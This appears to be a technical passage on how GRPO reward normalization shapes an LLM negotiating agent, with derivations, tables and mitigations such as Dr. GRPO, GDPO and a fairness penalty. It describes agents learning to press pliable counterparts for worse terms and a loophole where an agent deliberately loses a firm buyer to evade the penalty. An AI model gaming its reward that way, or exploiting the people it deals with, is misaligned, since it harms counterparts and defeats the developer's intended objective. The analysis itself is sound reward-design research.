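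*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a general proof that subtracting a constant baseline *b* from every reward does not change the average update. The subtraction adds −*b* × Σ *π* ∇ log *π* to the average update, where the sum runs over everything the agent might write. This sum equals the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1. The baseline does reduce the noise in the updates.

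The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's choices. If the agent chooses its counterpart and the developer subtracts that counterpart's average reward, every choice of counterpart scores zero on average. This could stop the agent from seeking out pliable counterparts, but it would still press for concessions from the ones it met.

Dividing the reward by the available surplus matters less under GRPO. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that any factor shared by all the runs in a group cancels, because it multiplies the rewards' differences from the group mean and their spread equally. The same arithmetic applies to a pure surplus reward. Every run against Ben has the same $60 of available surplus, so Ana's agent gets the same advantages whether the developer rewards dollars of surplus or the share of it. Without GRPO, that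 choice changed the best price for a stranger from $150 to $137.

The factor doesn't cancel if the reward also contains a term the developer hasn't divided, such as a closing bonus or the fixed penalty of −1 that Liu and colleagues used when training their buyer.

### Counterparts who always agree

A pure closing reward distinguishes the runs in a group only by whether they closed a deal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability that all *G* runs end the same way as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the probability that the counterpart agrees. For eight runs against a counterpart who agrees 95% of the time, this is 66%. In those groups every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing, as is the case in every group if the counterpart always agrees.

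When one of the eight runs fails, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each deal gets +0.38 regardless of its terms, so the agent gets no training signal to extract better terms.

Suppose the reward also includes a small surplus term, so that a deal scores 1 plus 0.01 times the agent's surplus share and no deal scores 0. If the share has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the surplus term has a standard deviation of 0.001, which looks too small to matter.

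If all eight runs close, however, *σ* is also about 0.001. A run with a share 0.1 above average then has an advantage of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.0001), or about 0.9. If half the runs close, *σ* is about 0.5 and the same extra share adds only 0.002. The table compares the differences in advantage with and without the division by the spread:

| | All runs close | Half the runs close |
|---|---|---|
| Closing instead of failing, with division | no failures to compare | 2 |
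| An extra 0.1 of the surplus, with division | 0.9 | 0.002 |
| Closing instead of failing, without division | no failures to compare | 1 |
| An extra 0.1 of the surplus, without division | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With the division, the agent learns to extract concessions from counterparts who always agree and to close deals with those who may refuse. This is derived from the formula, and no known experiment has tested it on a negotiator.

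Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same effect for a model that practises mathematics. They adjust an answer's reward by at most 0.05 based on how its reasoning unfolds, but only if the answer agrees with the majority. If all the answers agree, normalization nearly cancels the adjustment's small size, so the adjustment acts at close to full strength. If some disagree, its size still limits its effect.

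The stabilizer limits this effect. With a stabilizer of 0.0001, lowering the surplus term's weight from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the advantage from 0.9 to 0.09. With Gwak and Ritter's stabilizer, which is a hundred times smaller, the advantage would still be 0.9.

A counterpart who always agrees may be pliable or may just have received generous offers. An untrained agent that readily concedes closes deals with almost everyone, so the amplified surplus term would at first teach it to press almost everyone. Firm counterparts would then start to refuse. A single refusal in a group of eight raises *σ* from 0.001 to 0.33 and cuts the value of an extra 0.1 of the surplus from 0.9 to 0.003. The term would stay at nearly full strength with pliable counterparts because they keep agreeing. The agent would therefore learn to target them if it could tell them apart from firm ones.

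### When the division reverses the lesson

Pressing usually carries some risk, and the division in reward normalization can make the agent take far more risk than the reward justifies. In the earlier example, where the agent already has 40% of the surplus, pressing pliable buyers adds 15 points but loses 2% of them, while pressing firm buyers adds 2 points but loses 20%.

Suppose the reward is still 1 for a deal plus 0.01 times the share, and the agent currently presses in half its runs. The average advantage over all possible groups of eight, counting only the runs that pressed, indicates which way training moves it. A positive figure makes pressing more common. (The figures divide the total by all eight runs.)

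| | Pliable buyer | Firm buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for settling | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| Average reward for pressing | 0.985 | 0.803 |
| Push towards pressing, without division | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Push towards pressing, with division | +0.36 | −0.02 |

The agent earns a higher average reward by settling with both buyers than by pressing the pliable one. It learns to settle with both unless reward normalization includes the division step, in which case it learns to press the pliable buyer.

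The reason is that about 92% of the pliable buyer's groups contain no failure. In those groups, the runs that pressed have slightly higher rewards, and the division inflates the difference. In groups with a failure, training discourages pressing, but these groups are too rare to outweigh the rest. For the firm buyer, only about 43% of groups contain no failure.

If training continues, the agent learns to press the pliable buyer every time and the firm buyer about a third of the time. If prices also vary for reasons unrelated to pressing, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the share, it presses the pliable buyer every time and never presses the firm buyer. So the agent learns the targeting that the argument predicts, even though it should press nobody under this reward.

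This agent has only two options and can tell the buyers apart. A real model has many more options, and most training set-ups also limit how far one update can move it. But the reversal is not unique to this example. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a counterexample with three actions and groups of two runs, in which the division changes the direction of the average update. With two runs, the division preserves only which reward was higher, not by how much. The paper notes that this doesn't happen with rewards of 0 or 1.

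### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed removing the division by the spread because this division gives extra weight to questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The resulting algorithm, Dr. GRPO, also removes the division by response length. On mathematics problems, it maintained the models' performance and made their incorrect answers much shorter.

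When the reward depends only on whether a deal closes, removing the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, *σ*, makes only a modest difference. Bay and Yearick show that the size of a group's update is proportional to *σ* under GRPO, which keeps the division, and to *σ*² under Dr. GRPO, which removes it. A group with one failure in eight therefore has 66% as much influence as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. In very large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √*p* instead of the deal rate *p*. Both quantities are highest when every deal closes, but GRPO gives an improvement more than twice as much weight at a deal rate of 95% as at 50%. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the same formula and concludes that the normalization is part of the objective.

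Removal matters much more when the surplus term is tiny. After removal, an extra 0.1 of the surplus counts for 0.001 with every counterpart, and the agent in the pressing example settles with both buyers. But if a counterpart would agree however hard the agent pressed, better terms would still raise the reward, so the agent would still have an incentive to extract concessions. It would learn to demand them about 900 times more slowly, and might never learn to in a training run of realistic length.

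Slower learning of small reward terms can also be a drawback. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls (from −3 to 3) and another for the right format (0 or 1). With ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 76% of the trained model's answers had the correct format. Without that division, none did, although the model's accuracy was almost the same. A negotiator trained without the division might likewise fail to learn from a small penalty for misleading statements. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the size of the updates.

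*GDPO* proposes normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results. A developer using this method would have to apply the surplus term's weight of 0.01 after normalizing, because normalizing would cancel a weight inside the reward and give the surplus term as much weight as closing. With the weight applied afterward, an extra 0.1 of the surplus would count for about 0.01 instead of 0.9 when the counterpart always agrees. The method also divides by the spread across the whole batch of tasks, so the term's effect could become large again if every counterpart in the batch always agreed.

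Developers can also discard groups in which every run had the same outcome and sample replacements, as the DAPO algorithm does. If "outcome" means whether the deal closed, this removes exactly the groups in which the surplus term is amplified. If it means the total reward, those groups stay in because their surplus shares differ slightly. But discarding required 3.5 times as many samples in Bay and Yearick's simulation.

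Bergemann and colleagues' training formula divides by conversation length, which may matter for negotiators too. The division reinforces each word of an above-average conversation more when the conversation is short, and penalizes each word of a failed conversation less when it is long. This favors quick deals and drawn-out failures, regardless of the terms.

### Evidence from other tasks

The best controlled comparison comes from forecasting. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to assign probabilities to future events, with and without dividing rewards by their spread, and tested every saved version. The division made the probabilities progressively worse, mainly by making them too extreme, while the model picked the most likely outcome about as often as before. The result held under two scoring rules. Dividing by the spread can therefore change what a model learns from a graded reward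 in ways that don't show up in a simple success rate. For a negotiator, the deal rate could similarly stay the same while the terms got worse for some counterparts.

The effect can be hard to detect when rewards are 0 or 1. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model trained on school mathematics scored 52.6% with both divisions, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with neither.

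The amplified differences may also be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the division makes updates especially noisy for tasks on which rewards barely vary. A negotiator that always closes might learn from accidents of wording or rounding instead of learning to press for concessions. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar problem in a recommendation system whose reward for an item was the fraction of people who had named it. Under the division, a match with one person out of 40 could count as much as a match with all 40. One model's training broke down, but another trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its lists. They call the problem a worst case.

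Bergemann and colleagues' training run fits the derivation poorly. By the end of training, their 14B seller closed 99% of feasible deals against its practice partner, so about 92% of its groups on those cases would have contained no failed deal. The division should have made the surplus share a strong signal in those groups, yet the seller's share fell. However, the division would also have amplified any differences in consistency points. And at the initial overrun rate of 3.2%, about 23% of groups would have contained at least one conversation that scored zero for running too long, and that zero would have far outweighed the differences in surplus.

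A direct test would be to train the same model twice on a reward of 1 for a deal plus 0.01 times the surplus share, once with the division and once without. Each agent would face two sets of scripted counterparts with the same limits and recognisable signs of their type. One set would accept anything within their limits, and the other would refuse about half the time. The experimenter would record the agent's opening demands and surplus share with each set at regular intervals. If the derivation is right, the agent trained with the division should quickly start taking more from the counterparts who always agree, and the other agent should barely change.

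The division also makes updates larger overall, so the experimenter should adjust the learning rate to compensate. The experimenter could also train a third version of the agent with the surplus bonuses shuffled among the runs that closed in each group, a control that Gwak and Ritter suggest for their own experiment. Shuffling keeps the spread the same but breaks the link between each bonus and the terms of its deal. If this agent changed as much as the first one, amplified noise would be the better explanation.

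### A penalty for unequal terms

To remove the incentive itself, a developer has to change which behavior earns the highest reward. One way is to penalize the agent for getting different terms from similar counterparts.

Take the seller with a cost of 50 and two buyers who can both afford 90. The agent's surplus share can reach 1 with the pliable buyer and 0.25 with the firm one. Suppose that for each such pair the agent earns

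*F*₁ + *F*₂ − *λ*(*F*₁ − *F*₂)²

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are its shares from the pliable and firm buyers and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. The firm buyer always pays 60. The best price for the pliable buyer falls as *λ* rises, and so does the principal's gain:

| Penalty strength *λ* | Pliable buyer pays | Principal's gain from both sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 |
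| 5 | 64 | 24 |
| Very large | 60 | 20 |

The principal loses up to 30 of its original gain of 50. No known experiment has measured how much such a penalty reduces the principal's gain when applied to a trained negotiator. It could also reduce the deal rate.

If the penalty applies only to closed deals, the agent can avoid it by deliberately losing the firm buyer and selling to the pliable one for 90, which scores 1. Once *λ* exceeds about 0.44, this scores higher than selling to both. Counting a failed sale as a share of zero closes the loophole. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to press firm buyers harder, because raising their price narrows the gap just as lowering the pliable buyer's price does.

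The developer also has to make sure that GRPO doesn't cancel the penalty. If the program calculates the gap between the average shares from the two buyers and subtracts the same penalty from every run in the pliable buyer's group, the group's average reward falls by the same amount. The advantages don't change, so the agent learns nothing from the penalty. Each run needs its own penalty, based on the distance between its share and the average share from the firm buyer.

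If the agent does this under the earlier reward of 1 plus 0.01 times the share, a small penalty is enough. When every run closes, the division enlarges the penalty and the surplus term by the same factor, so only their relative size matters. A *λ* of 0.02 lowers the pliable buyer's best price to 70.

A developer might instead give each run in a group a random buyer from a pool of similar ones, and penalize differences between pairs of runs. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the group average weakens rewards of this kind. With eight runs, the penalty keeps three-sevenths of its intended weight, which multiplying *λ* by 7/3 corrects. With two runs, both incur the same penalty, so subtracting the average cancels it. In one of the paper's experiments, a model trained on pairs of answers was supposed to match the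 range of opinions in human surveys, but it collapsed onto the majority answer and ended up further from the human results than before training.

Finally, the developer has to decide which counterparts are similar and what counts as equal terms. A simulator can match buyers by their limits, but in real negotiations nobody on the seller's side knows those limits. If the limits differ, giving buyers equal shares of the surplus means charging them different prices. If Ana's agent took half the surplus from each buyer, Dev would pay $107.50 for the bicycle and Ben would pay $130. Equal prices would leave Dev with a smaller share of the surplus than Ben.
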